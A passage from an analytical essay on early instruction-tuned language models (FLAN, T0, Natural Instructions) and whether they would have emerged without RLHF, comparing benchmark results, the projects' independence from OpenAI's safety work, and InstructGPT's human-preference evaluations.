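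The T0 models trained for 12,200 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of up to 1,024 input tokens. That is at most 12.8 billion input tokens, about 52 times FLAN's total. But T0 was much smaller than FLAN, and one run took only 27 hours on 512 TPUv3 cores, or 13,824 core-hours, compared with FLAN's 7,680. Webson and colleagues expected dozens of organizations to be able to repeat the work.

The main T0 model matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The table shows the median score across all prompts for each dataset and the score expected from random guessing.

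| Held-out dataset | Guessing | Untuned T5, 11B | T0, 3B | T0, 11B, one prompt per training dataset | T0, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| CommitmentBank (inference) | 33 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 78.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 (hard inference) | 33 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 42.4 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 50 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 87.5 | 90.8 |
| StoryCloze | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 93.0 | 94.7 |
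| HellaSwag | 25 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 57.2 | 60.5 |
| Average of all 11 | | 43.2 | 51.6 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

The published comparison may understate T0's advantage for ordinary users. GPT-3's developers reported results for only one prompt per dataset, and the T0 team suspected it was the best of several. They tested GPT-3 on their own ten RTE prompts through OpenAI's paid service. The one that matched the GPT-3 paper's prompt scored 58.8, and the other nine had a median of 53, hardly better than guessing. T0's median over the same ten prompts was 81. Users who wrote their own prompts would have found T0 far more dependable, at least on this task.

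HellaSwag and Winogrande were the two exceptions. On HellaSwag, T0's score rose from 34 to 58 when the researchers removed the instructions and had it complete the passage. Removing the instructions made no substantial difference on Winogrande.

The team also varied the number of prompts per training dataset. Going from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 test datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on 7. Adding the turned-around prompts, which brought the average to about eight, raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on 8. These gains were fairly small, and about three-quarters of the total improvement over the untuned model came with the first prompt. Averaged over the 11 datasets, the median score was 43 without tuning, 57 with one prompt per dataset, 60 with 5.7 and 63 with the full set.

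Training on more datasets also helped. The team expanded T0's training mixture from 39 datasets to 49 and then 55, and the median score rose each time on all five datasets that were still held out. The spread in scores between prompts didn't shrink reliably, so the larger mixtures didn't consistently make the model less sensitive to wording.

### Does instruction tuning hurt small models?

Wei and colleagues tuned five sizes of the same base model, with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved on held-out tasks, while the other three got worse. The researchers suggested that a small model uses all its capacity to learn the 40 or so training tasks, and a large one has enough left over to learn to follow instructions in general.

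T0 seemed to contradict this. Even the 3-billion-parameter version scored well above the untuned 11-billion-parameter model on five of the 11 datasets, and about the same on the other six.

The disagreement affects who could have used instruction tuning to make a steerable model in 2021. If the method worked only on models with tens of billions of parameters, only a few well-funded labs could have done so, but if it worked at 3 billion, a university group could have used a model Google had already released for free.

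Webson and colleagues offered two explanations. First, their model had a different design and pretraining, and earlier work had found that filling in missing text was much better preparation for fine-tuning. Second, their prompts were more varied, which they thought could explain why extra prompts helped T0 but not FLAN.

With only one prompt per dataset, T0's training had much less variety, but the model still gained 14 points on average. This counts somewhat against the second explanation. The model had 11 billion parameters, though, so variety might matter more in a smaller one.

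T0's tests were also poorly suited to detecting harm from instruction tuning. The untuned T5 scored close to chance on nearly every dataset, so its scores had little room to fall. On all six datasets where the 3-billion-parameter T0 failed to improve, both models were near chance. T0 also trained on up to 52 times as many tokens as FLAN, which could have helped or hurt small models.

Later work partly supports the explanation based on model design. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) compared models pretrained with several designs and objectives, both before and after tuning on T0's data. Decoder-only models that had learned next-token prediction did best straight after pretraining, but encoder-decoder models that had learned to fill in missing text did best after tuning. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One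 Million GPU Hours?* (2022) accepts both findings and describes the decision to train a decoder-only model first and consider adapting it for tuning later.

Even if encoder-decoder models have an advantage, instruction tuning can also improve small decoder-only models. Wei and colleagues describe another group's work with GPT-2 Large, a decoder-only model with 770 million parameters, in which instructions and worked examples each improved performance. And when Google tuned its PaLM models on far more tasks in 2022 to make Flan-PaLM, even the 8-billion-parameter model improved. The harm FLAN's team saw therefore probably came from their particular training method rather than a general limit on small models. It is still unclear which part of the method caused it, because these later projects changed several things at once.

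### Do the models understand the instructions?

A model could score well on these tests without using the instruction as a person would. Two sentences followed by a yes-or-no question are usually an inference problem, regardless of the wording, so a model could learn to recognize the task from the layout.

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this by writing bad instructions on purpose. Webson also co-led the T0 project, whose paper takes no position on why prompts work. They wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference and tested them mostly on the RTE dataset. Some were proper instructions, such as "Are we justified in saying that". Some asked for a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. Others put an irrelevant sentence about cooking stock, or nothing at all, between the two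 sentences the model had to compare.

Bad instructions mostly didn't make the models do much worse, though they should have if the models were following them. When the researchers trained models on small numbers of examples, the models given irrelevant templates learned as quickly as those given proper ones. This held for every model they tried, including GPT-3, which received its examples in the prompt.

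Without any examples, only the T0 models did much better than guessing, and how much the instructions mattered depended on the model's size and training. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about equally well with proper and misleading instructions. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did better with proper instructions than with irrelevant or wildly misleading ones, but not better than with mildly misleading ones, such as asking whether one sentence paraphrases the other. Only T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with every kind of bad instruction.

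Even T0++ scored 78% on RTE when the prompt asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered that question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ was evidently still judging whether one sentence followed from the other, a failure of steerability that a benchmark with only correct instructions would not reveal.

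The choice of answer words affected performance more than the instructions did. When ALBERT, a small model, was trained on 32 examples with a good instruction, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered its score by 22 points. T0 learned more slowly from a good instruction with "cat" and "dog" as the answers than from an irrelevant instruction with "yes" and "no". People can learn arbitrary answer words like these within a few trials.

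Webson and Pavlick consider two objections to their conclusion. The first is that the models might be too weak at inference for the quality of the instruction to matter. This is plausible for untuned models given no examples, which performed near chance, so the researchers relied mainly on tests where the models had some training and did fairly well. The second is that the prompt might have no effect on the models. If so, all the templates should have worked equally well, but most models did much worse with no words between the sentences, and at least somewhat worse with one kind of misleading instruction or the other. The prompts clearly affected the models, though often not through their meaning.

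The scoring method allows a more charitable reading. The researchers compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers, so a model could not respond to a silly question with an objection or a request for clarification. A person shown two sentences with a remark about cooking stock between them, and allowed to answer only "yes" or "no", might also guess that the question was whether the second sentence followed from the first. This excuses the models' answers to irrelevant prompts, but not their answers to the question about grammar, which was clear.

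In *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, Orlanski (2022) collected 95 prompts written for different tasks and ran all of them on eight datasets with the 3-billion-parameter T0. A dataset's own prompts did best on only one of the eight. On RTE, its own prompts had a median accuracy of 61%, while prompts written for mathematics problems reached 73%. Prompts did much better when they listed the possible answers, especially as clearly separated choices, which suggests that layout accounted for much of a prompt's effect.

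His results are weaker evidence than they may appear. He adapted the borrowed prompts to each dataset and often added a few words about the real task, which improved accuracy on average, so the prompts weren't entirely wrong. Several datasets were so hard for this model that every prompt scored close to chance, which makes the ranking of prompts on them mostly noise. He also tested only the smallest T0, which Webson and Pavlick had found least able to distinguish a good instruction from a misleading one.

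There is better evidence that the content of an instruction can matter. In the *Super-NaturalInstructions* experiments, models did better when given written task definitions. Wei and colleagues also show that when they reversed a question about a review's sentiment, FLAN correctly changed its answer. A model that relied on layout alone could not have done this, though it is a single hand-picked example. The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because an instruction can give a model useful information about an unfamiliar task, and the same model can still fall back on a familiar task when the layout suggests one.

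T0++ differed from the 11-billion-parameter T0 only in having more training datasets, and it was better at telling good instructions from bad. This is some evidence that broader training would reduce the problem. But nearly all of its training prompts asked for the obvious task for the input and came with an answer that matched. To learn that the instruction takes priority over the obvious task, a model probably needs to see the same input with many different requests. The templates in FLAN and T0 that reversed the task provided a little of this.

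## How independent of AI safety work were these projects?

Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0 are good evidence about a world without RLHF only if they would have existed in that world. One reason to doubt that they would have is that OpenAI was already offering customers models trained to follow instructions before any of the three teams published. Another is that all three teams compared their work with GPT-3, which was built partly by people worried about AI safety.

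### Who released what, and when

| Date | First public version | Developer | Training | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Early "instruct" models | OpenAI | Supervised, on human-written demonstrations | Use of the models through OpenAI's API, with a waitlist |
| April 2021 | Natural Instructions | Arizona State University, Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | Supervised, on tasks written for crowdworkers | Paper and dataset |
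| September 2021 | FLAN | Google | Supervised, on rewritten research datasets | Paper and code for loading the data |
| October 2021 | T0 | BigScience | Supervised, on rewritten research datasets | Paper, prompts and trained models |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT paper | OpenAI | Supervised, then RLHF | Paper describing the full method |

OpenAI gave the January 2021 date a year later, when it announced InstructGPT. It therefore had supervised instruction tuning in a product three months before Natural Instructions came out and eight months before FLAN.

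Ouyang and colleagues explain that customers seldom wrote instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI needed contractors to write the first training prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some came with several worked examples, and some matched the uses people had described when applying for API access. Once customers had a model that followed instructions, OpenAI could use their requests to train the next one.

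OpenAI's first supervised instruct models probably came from the safety side of the company. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that members of his RLHF team began applying their results in production, an effort Ryan Lowe ended up leading. Lowe later co-led the InstructGPT project. So a world without RLHF might also have lacked these models, even though OpenAI trained them without reinforcement learning.

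Few people could try OpenAI's Instruct models at first because developers had to join a waitlist for the API. On November 18, 2021, OpenAI ended the waitlist for developers in supported countries and listed the "Instruct Series" among the past year's improvements (OpenAI, 2021). All three outside projects had published by then.

### Motives, people and money

The InstructGPT paper was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, and its stated purpose was alignment. Ouyang and colleagues call the base model's training objective "misaligned" with following instructions helpfully and safely.

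The other teams had different reasons. Mishra and colleagues thought T5 and GPT-3 had made it worth reviving the idea of a machine that uses the instructions it is given to decide what to do, which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had outlined around 1960. Wei and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in GPT-3, which did much worse on many tasks when its prompt contained no examples. Researchers had also suggested that language models learn many tasks by accident from their training text. Sanh, Webson and colleagues, who built T0, wanted to know whether teaching tasks deliberately would give a smaller model the same ability.

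Wei and colleagues at Google warned that a model needing less data and expertise could increase risks as well as benefits, and they suggested using fine-tuning to reduce bias. But these concerns are about present-day misuse and fairness, which are quite different from the worries about advanced AI that led Christiano to RLHF.

The three outside papers share no authors with the GPT-3 or InstructGPT papers. Comparing authors is a useful check because researchers write introductions for reviewers, and someone privately worried about advanced AI could have written any of the introductions here.

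At Google, Maarten Bosma conceived FLAN and built the first version. His team thanks Daniel De Freitas for helping to start the project and for access to computing resources. De Freitas also helped pretrain LaMDA-PT, the base model for both FLAN and the LaMDA chatbot, so FLAN's closest ties were to Google's work on conversation.

Natural Instructions continued earlier research on question answering and task descriptions. Mishra and colleagues credit its inspiration to discussions with Nicholas Lourie, who had co-written the ZEST paper on task descriptions. Two of the project's four authors, Daniel Khashabi and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, had worked on UnifiedQA.

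T0 had a more direct link to people interested in alignment. Two of its roughly 40 authors, Stella Biderman and Leo Gao, belonged to EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models and had some members working on alignment. But the four lead authors came from Hugging Face (a company that hosts open AI models), Brown University and the data company Snorkel AI, so the project probably didn't depend on EleutherAI.

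The funding doesn't suggest a safety motive either. Google paid for FLAN and gave BigScience the computing credits it used to train T0. The T0 team ran its evaluations on a French public supercomputer and received some money from France's national research agency. The first version of the Natural Instructions paper names no funders, but a later version lists support from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

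### What the teams took from OpenAI

Some of the ideas behind instruction tuning are older than GPT-3. Dan Goldwasser and Dan Roth published "Learning from natural instructions" in 2014, and McCann and colleagues trained one model on ten tasks phrased as questions in 2018. UnifiedQA came out in early May 2020, a few weeks before the GPT-3 paper. Efrat and Levy tried giving crowdworkers' instructions to a language model in October 2020, so OpenAI's instruct models can't have been the source of the central idea in Natural Instructions.

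FLAN may have owed more to OpenAI. In the first version of their paper, from September 2021, Wei and colleagues noted that OpenAI's beta Instruct Series seemed to have similar goals but that no paper about it was available yet. We can't tell whether they knew about OpenAI's models when the project began.

Google could have learned from a product with no paper that a large model can learn to follow instructions, which is useful to know before spending months on a similar project, but it would have learned much less about how to train one. The two companies also used quite different data. OpenAI paid people to write good answers to customers' requests, while Google rewrote 62 existing datasets.

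Mishra and colleagues had the most direct help from OpenAI, which gave them academic access to GPT-3 through the API. In April 2021 they tested davinci, a version of GPT-3 without instruction tuning, and switched to davinci-instruct only in a later version of the paper. Usage limits kept them to 50 examples per task, and they couldn't fine-tune GPT-3, so they used the much smaller BART to study training.

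Without OpenAI's help, the paper would have lost its comparison with GPT-3 but kept its main evidence for instruction tuning, which is that BART did better on held-out tasks when given instructions.

The other two teams needed even less from OpenAI. The T0 team used the API to check how sensitive base GPT-3 was to prompt wording on one dataset, and the FLAN team took its GPT-3 scores from published results. None of the three projects trained a model on text from OpenAI's models.

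The OpenAI safety researchers who applied RLHF to language models also drew on some work from outside AI safety. Ouyang and colleagues cite all three projects as related work, and they trained versions of GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data to compare with InstructGPT. They also acknowledge the influence of earlier work that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue and translation systems.

### GPT-3 as a shared starting point

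The three teams could have developed their training method without RLHF, but they worked in a field that GPT-3 had changed by showing that a large language model could attempt many tasks from a prompt. GPT-3 also gave other researchers a baseline to beat. The T0 team kept the datasets used to test GPT-3 out of the main T0 model's training so that the comparison would be fair.

Several of GPT-3's 31 authors had also worked on RLHF. Tom Brown, the first author, and Dario Amodei, the last, co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with Christiano and Leike. Jeffrey Wu and Daniel Ziegler worked on both GPT-3 and OpenAI's 2020 project that used RLHF to train models to summarize text. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the RLHF team had to build significant infrastructure for working with language models because its project ran in parallel with GPT-2.

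In a comment on that post, Christiano says the big argument that safety researchers did harm comes from "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models", not from RLHF. He had worked on both, so he is partly describing his own record, but he is also defending the research he is best known for.

Christiano doesn't estimate how much safety-motivated staff sped up GPT-3, and a list of authors isn't enough to determine that. OpenAI had other people who wanted to build large language models, so it might have built GPT-3 without the safety-motivated staff. But FLAN and T0 do little to answer the criticism Christiano considers stronger. A critic could accept that Google would have developed instruction tuning without RLHF and still argue that safety researchers sped up the development of models worth tuning.

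### What near-simultaneous discovery shows

When several groups reach the same idea within months, removing any one of them usually makes little difference. *The Flan Collection*, a 2023 paper from Google, places Natural Instructions, FLAN and BigScience's prompts in a "first wave" of public collections that appeared "in rapid succession".

FLAN and T0 came out about six weeks apart. BigScience, which made T0, describes FLAN as concurrent work that uses largely the same method. It would have had very little time to copy FLAN, since it had to build its prompt-writing software, collect prompts from dozens of volunteers and train the models. The two teams also chose different kinds of base model and reached opposite conclusions about small models, as separate projects might.

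The projects did have some connections to each other. The FLAN and T0 papers both cite Natural Instructions. The FLAN team thanks Ellie Pavlick for feedback on its study design partway through the project, and Pavlick was also working with Albert Webson, one of T0's lead authors, on whether models understand their prompts. The T0 team thanks Ruiqi Zhong for early discussions, and both teams cite Zhong's work on recasting many datasets as yes-or-no questions. These connections make the three papers weaker evidence than three fully independent discoveries would be.

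A shared cause such as GPT-3 weakens the inference further. Suppose that $k$ groups work independently, and each has a probability $p$ of developing instruction tuning within some period. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If three groups each have an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, and $p$ is 0.5 (an invented value), the probability that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. Removing one group lowers it only to 75%. But if each group's chance depends heavily on having seen GPT-3, and would be only 0.1 without it, removing GPT-3 lowers the probability to about 27%, even with all three groups still at work. The papers appeared within months of each other, which shows that $p$ was fairly high when GPT-3 existed, but not how far it would have fallen without GPT-3.

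Some evidence suggests it wouldn't have fallen to 0.1. UnifiedQA was already training one model on many datasets before GPT-3 appeared, and T0's base model came from T5, which Google had released in 2019. But without GPT-3's example, a group might have been satisfied with a good question-answering system and had less reason to test whether a model could follow instructions for unfamiliar types of task.

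GPT-3 is less of a problem for judging what RLHF contributed, because OpenAI trained it without RLHF. GPT-3 could still have existed without RLHF, and other researchers would have had the same reasons to improve on it. OpenAI's instruct API is the shared cause that might not have existed, since it seems to have come from the RLHF team.

There is little evidence that the API drove the other projects. The central idea of Natural Instructions came before the API, and BigScience had its own reasons for testing multitask training. Google's team is the most likely to have been influenced, but the other two projects would remain even without FLAN. So somebody would very probably still have developed instruction tuning without RLHF.

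The case that RLHF itself was inevitable is weaker. Oliver Habryka, who credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, told Christiano in early 2023 that he would find that case more persuasive if organizations "not directly downstream" of Christiano's involvement had RLHF teams. He could name only one capabilities-focused AI lab that had set up its own RLHF pipeline, Anthropic, and he discounted it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

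Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka objected that Schulman was motivated by safety too. Instruction tuning meets Habryka's standard much more easily than RLHF does, because Google, the Allen Institute and BigScience had all developed it outside OpenAI by the end of 2021.

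## Did models tuned on research datasets do what users asked for?

Google and BigScience developed instruction tuning without RLHF, but they tested their models mostly on research datasets. OpenAI tuned models on the same training data, FLAN and T0, and tested them on requests from its own customers. These models did better than untuned GPT-3 but clearly worse than InstructGPT. They also did worse than a simpler OpenAI model trained by supervised learning alone, so the lack of reinforcement learning can't fully explain the gap with InstructGPT.

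### OpenAI's test

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on FLAN's data and one on the data for T0++. They did this instead of testing the original FLAN and T0 models so that every model in the comparison had the same base. FLAN's data contained 1.2 million examples. The T0++ data contained 96 million, which the researchers cut to about a million to keep the two datasets comparable. From each training run, they kept the version that their reward model scored highest, which in both cases had been trained on 896,000 examples.

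The test prompts came from customers whose requests were not in the training data. Contractors rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ranked the answers to each prompt. This table shows how often they preferred InstructGPT to each of the other models, all of them the same size:

| Compared with | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 78 ± 4% |
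| Supervised baseline | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 with a specially chosen prompt | 71 ± 4% |

The supervised baseline is GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations, of which there were about 13,000. Raters preferred the FLAN version to this baseline 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues describe both as "slightly worse" than the baseline. That seems too mild, because the baseline beat them by about as much as InstructGPT beat the baseline.

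Two of the researchers found the specially chosen prompt through a small competition. Each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions when placed before a request, and they used the reward model to choose the winner. In average ratings, the FLAN and T0 versions did about as well as GPT-3 with this prompt. For OpenAI's customers, then, training on nearly a million research examples helped about as much as adding one good prompt, though it saved them from having to find the prompt.

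These results measure which answer raters liked better, which is not quite the same as steerability. A model can attempt every task and still lose most comparisons to one that writes better answers. The contractors also recorded whether each answer failed to follow the instruction, but the published results for that label leave out the FLAN and T0 versions. Raters liked GPT-3's answers better after it was tuned on research data, but we don't know how often the tuned models attempted the task.

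### What customers were asking for

OpenAI's main explanation is that research datasets contain the wrong mix of tasks. Researchers prefer tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and questions with short answers. Contractors sorted the customers' prompts by type, and found a different mix:

| Type of request | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement | 45.6% |
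| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Classification and both kinds of question answering make up about 18% of the prompts, while generation and brainstorming make up about 57%. One of OpenAI's example prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and inference datasets contain nothing like it. BigScience also required targets to contain only the answer, which would have taught T0 to be brief where a customer wanted detail.

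Ouyang and colleagues also suggest that research datasets lack varied inputs, at least of the kinds that interest real users. A dataset may hold 30,000 film reviews, but a model that has learned to classify the first thousand gains little from the rest.

The breakdown probably understates how much classification customers did. OpenAI took the prompts from the Playground, a web page where people try out models, and excluded requests sent by customers' finished products. It also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most about 200 per customer. A company that sorts thousands of support messages with the same instruction would therefore contribute very few prompts. The table is better evidence of what people tried than of how much they used the models for each purpose. What people tried is arguably the more useful measure for judging a general assistant.

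Scores on research tests were a poor guide to what raters liked. Raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but it scored lower on several standard tests when given no examples. The score fell from 64.3 for GPT-3 to 59.9 for InstructGPT on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and from 27.5 to 15.2 on DROP, which requires reasoning about numbers in a passage. The French-to-English translation score fell from 38.9 to 34.3. To limit these drops, the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning stage, but the drops remained.

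The explanation based on task types is plausible, but the overall win rates don't test it directly. If it is right, a comparison by type of request should show the FLAN version coming much closer to InstructGPT on classification prompts than on requests for stories.

### How fair was the comparison?

OpenAI ran the test on its own customers' requests, using its own raters, and InstructGPT had an advantage on both counts.

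The main raters were contractors who had also produced InstructGPT's training data, so a model trained on their preferences would naturally suit them. They also knew OpenAI's guidelines and could ask its researchers about difficult cases. As a check, Ouyang and colleagues hired other contractors who had produced no training data, and these new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. This makes it less likely that InstructGPT had merely learned one small group's tastes, but the new raters came from the same two suppliers, and the check didn't cover the FLAN and T0 versions.

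OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This put InstructGPT at a slight disadvantage, because the contractors judged it by a somewhat different standard from the one it was trained on.

The prompts were a larger problem because they came from people using OpenAI's earlier instruct models, who would have learned what those models did well. Anyone who found the models useless presumably stopped sending requests. For most of the project, customers also had to get through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees' contacts. The researchers repeated their comparison with GPT-3 on prompts written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. But the published ratings of the FLAN and T0 versions all use prompts written for instruct models.

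Using OpenAI's reward model to choose between versions probably helped the FLAN and T0 models, though it may sound like another bias. The reward model predicts what OpenAI's raters will like, so choosing by its scores favored the versions most likely to do well in this test. The FLAN model's score also stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, which suggests that longer training wouldn't have fixed its poor results.

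OpenAI put more work into tuning its own baseline than the FLAN and T0 versions. It tried five learning rates for the large supervised model and searched for the best number of passes through the data, but tried two learning rates for each of the others. The T0 data had also worked well in an encoder-decoder model, whereas GPT-3 is decoder-only. Google or BigScience might have got somewhat better results from their own data, although it is hard to believe that better settings would have closed so wide a gap.

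The ranking was different on *Super-NaturalInstructions*, where Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT, and T0 scored far below both. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether InstructGPT had trained on any of their test tasks, because OpenAI's data was private. Any overlap would have helped InstructGPT, so it can't explain Tk-Instruct's win.

The two tests are consistent, because the winning model in each had been trained on the kind of request being tested. T0 lost both, probably in part because its training data didn't match either test. OpenAI's test, despite its biases, is more relevant to when labs would have had useful assistants, because its prompts came from people who wanted something done.

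### Was the difference due to data or reinforcement learning?

InstructGPT's 78% win rate over the FLAN version doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models also differ in their supervised data. The supervised baseline allows us to examine these two differences separately.

OpenAI trained the baseline and the FLAN version from the same base model by the same general method, but raters preferred the baseline about 70% of the time. They preferred it to the T0 version about 73% of the time. None of the three models used reinforcement learning, so the difference must come mainly from the training data, though OpenAI's more careful tuning may also have contributed.

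The baseline was also trained on only 12,725 prompts, about a seventieth of the number of examples the FLAN version had seen. Only 1,430 came from customers. Contractors wrote the other 11,295, which were less varied than their number suggests. A contractor often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into several training prompts by choosing different sets of examples.

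The median length of OpenAI's demonstrations was 18 tokens, or about a sentence, for prompts written by contractors and 39 tokens for prompts from customers. So OpenAI didn't beat the research datasets simply by collecting long answers. Its contractors had written a wide range of tasks, and a lab with no interest in RLHF could have hired people to do the same.

The baseline did benefit from RLHF in one respect. Its loss on new demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the training data, which is normally a sign to stop. But Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving with more passes, so they trained for 16 passes and used the reward model to choose the final version. A team without a reward model could have discovered this improvement by asking people to rate the outputs, but would probably have stopped too early if it watched only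 the loss.

Adding RLHF produced another large gain, with raters preferring InstructGPT to the baseline 73.4% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because InstructGPT also learned from far more customer requests. Customers wrote about 26,600 of the prompts used to train the reward model and all 31,144 used in the reinforcement learning stage.

To isolate the effect of RLHF, OpenAI would have needed to spend the same amount of contractors' time on more demonstrations for customers' prompts, then compare a model trained on them with InstructGPT. RLHF might still have done better, because writing a good answer takes longer than ranking a few, but its measured advantage would probably have been smaller.

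### Why the win rates don't add up

It is tempting to put all these models on one scale and ask how much of InstructGPT's lead came from data and how much from RLHF. Elo ratings, originally developed for chess, offer a way to do this. If one player beats another with probability $p$, the gap between their ratings is

$$D = 400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A win rate of 50% gives a gap of zero. InstructGPT's 73.4% against the supervised baseline gives

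$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.734}{0.266} \approx 176 \text{ points}.$$

By the same formula, the FLAN version is about 149 points below the baseline and the T0 version about 175 points below. Better data and RLHF seem to have contributed almost equally to InstructGPT's lead over the T0 version.

Elo gaps are supposed to add, so InstructGPT should be about 351 points above the T0 version. Turning that back into a win rate gives

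$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-351/400}} \approx 88\%.$$

When raters compared the two models directly, they preferred InstructGPT only 79% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 230 points. The prediction for the FLAN version is also too high, at 87% compared with the observed 78%.

Sampling error is unlikely to account for this. Even if both win rates against the baseline were off by their full two-point margins in the directions that lower the prediction most, the prediction for the T0 version would still be 86%, above the top of the observed range (83%).

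One possible explanation is that the models differ a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Suppose that on 40% of prompts any two answers are about equally good, so each model wins half the time. To reach 73.4% overall, InstructGPT must then beat the baseline on 89% of the remaining prompts, and the T0 version must beat it on only 11% of them. Applying the Elo formula to those prompts alone predicts that InstructGPT beats the T0 version on about 98% of them. Averaged with the even prompts, this comes to

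$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.98 \approx 79\%.$$

That matches the observed figure, and the same assumption gives 79% for the FLAN version, close to the observed 78%. The match doesn't prove this is what happened, because the 40% is invented, but it shows that an overall win rate can hide a very uneven pattern.

Like Elo ratings, OpenAI's reward model turns score differences into preference probabilities. But it scores answers to each prompt separately, so the differences can vary by prompt, while a single Elo rating per model gives the same difference between two models on every prompt.

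The result for GPT-3 with the specially chosen prompt is even stranger. Ouyang and colleagues rank prompted GPT-3 below the supervised baseline, yet InstructGPT beat it 71% of the time and the baseline 73.4% of the time. The margins of error overlap, but a clearly weaker model should have lost more often. Combining win rates from separate comparisons is risky, so the apparently equal contributions of data and RLHF are only a rough indication that both mattered.

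### The models OpenAI offered to customers

Most customers in 2022 used a different model from the InstructGPT in the paper. In January, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were the default in its API and named RLHF as the core technique behind them. In a footnote, it added that the deployed versions used "a similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later.

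The description came in an index of models for researchers. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries for the two best-known instruct models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003:

| Model | Available | Training after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Early instruct models | From January 2021 | Supervised, on human demonstrations |
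| text-davinci-002 | By March 2022 | FeedME: supervised, on demonstrations and on model outputs that raters scored 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | Late November 2022 | PPO, with a reward model trained on human comparisons |

Many people outside OpenAI had assumed that text-davinci-002 used RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects its writer's earlier claim that the model's odd behavior was "due to RLHF". The writer had repeated this to dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. A later post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of deliberate deception. One commenter replied that OpenAI never explicitly equated the two models, but that its documentation was easy to misread and the company did little to clear things up. The footnote makes an outright lie harder to establish, but a reader of the announcement would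 naturally have concluded that customers were getting an RLHF model.

For most of 2022, people who thought they were seeing the benefits of RLHF were often using a model that OpenAI had trained without PPO. Scale, the data company that supplied some of OpenAI's raters, made the same distinction in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, calling text-davinci-003 "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model".

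Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 should show what PPO added in a real product. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano mentions head-to-head comparisons that showed "real but modest effects on similar tasks", but he gives no figures. Other commenters relied on their own experience. One, who had used the API most days for about a year, found that the big improvement came with the move from the base model to text-davinci-002, while the gains from text-davinci-003 were "decidedly less clear". Another agreed, adding that you could tell text-davinci-002 what to do and it would "usually at least try to do what you say", which is close to what it means for a model to be steerable.

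Some commenters disputed that the later change was small. One had used text-davinci-002 to generate dialogue and run informal Turing tests, with unimpressive results, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at conversation from its release. Another pointed out that similar scores on ordinary tests are little evidence of how a product behaves when hostile users try to make it misbehave. Both points concern readiness for chat, so the two models could still have differed only slightly in how well they followed single instructions.

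The model names also make these comparisons look simpler than they are. Commenters noted that text-davinci-002 was built on GPT-3.5, a stronger base than the original GPT-3, so its improvement over the original davinci didn't come only from fine-tuning. The two later models reportedly shared a base, but OpenAI may have changed other things between them. These reports are reasonable evidence that text-davinci-002 was steerable, but weak evidence of exactly how much PPO contributed.

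### Does FeedME count as RLHF?

FeedME makes the distinction between supervised learning and RLHF less clear. People's ratings determine which model outputs go into the training data, but it uses no reinforcement learning algorithm and, by OpenAI's description, no reward model.

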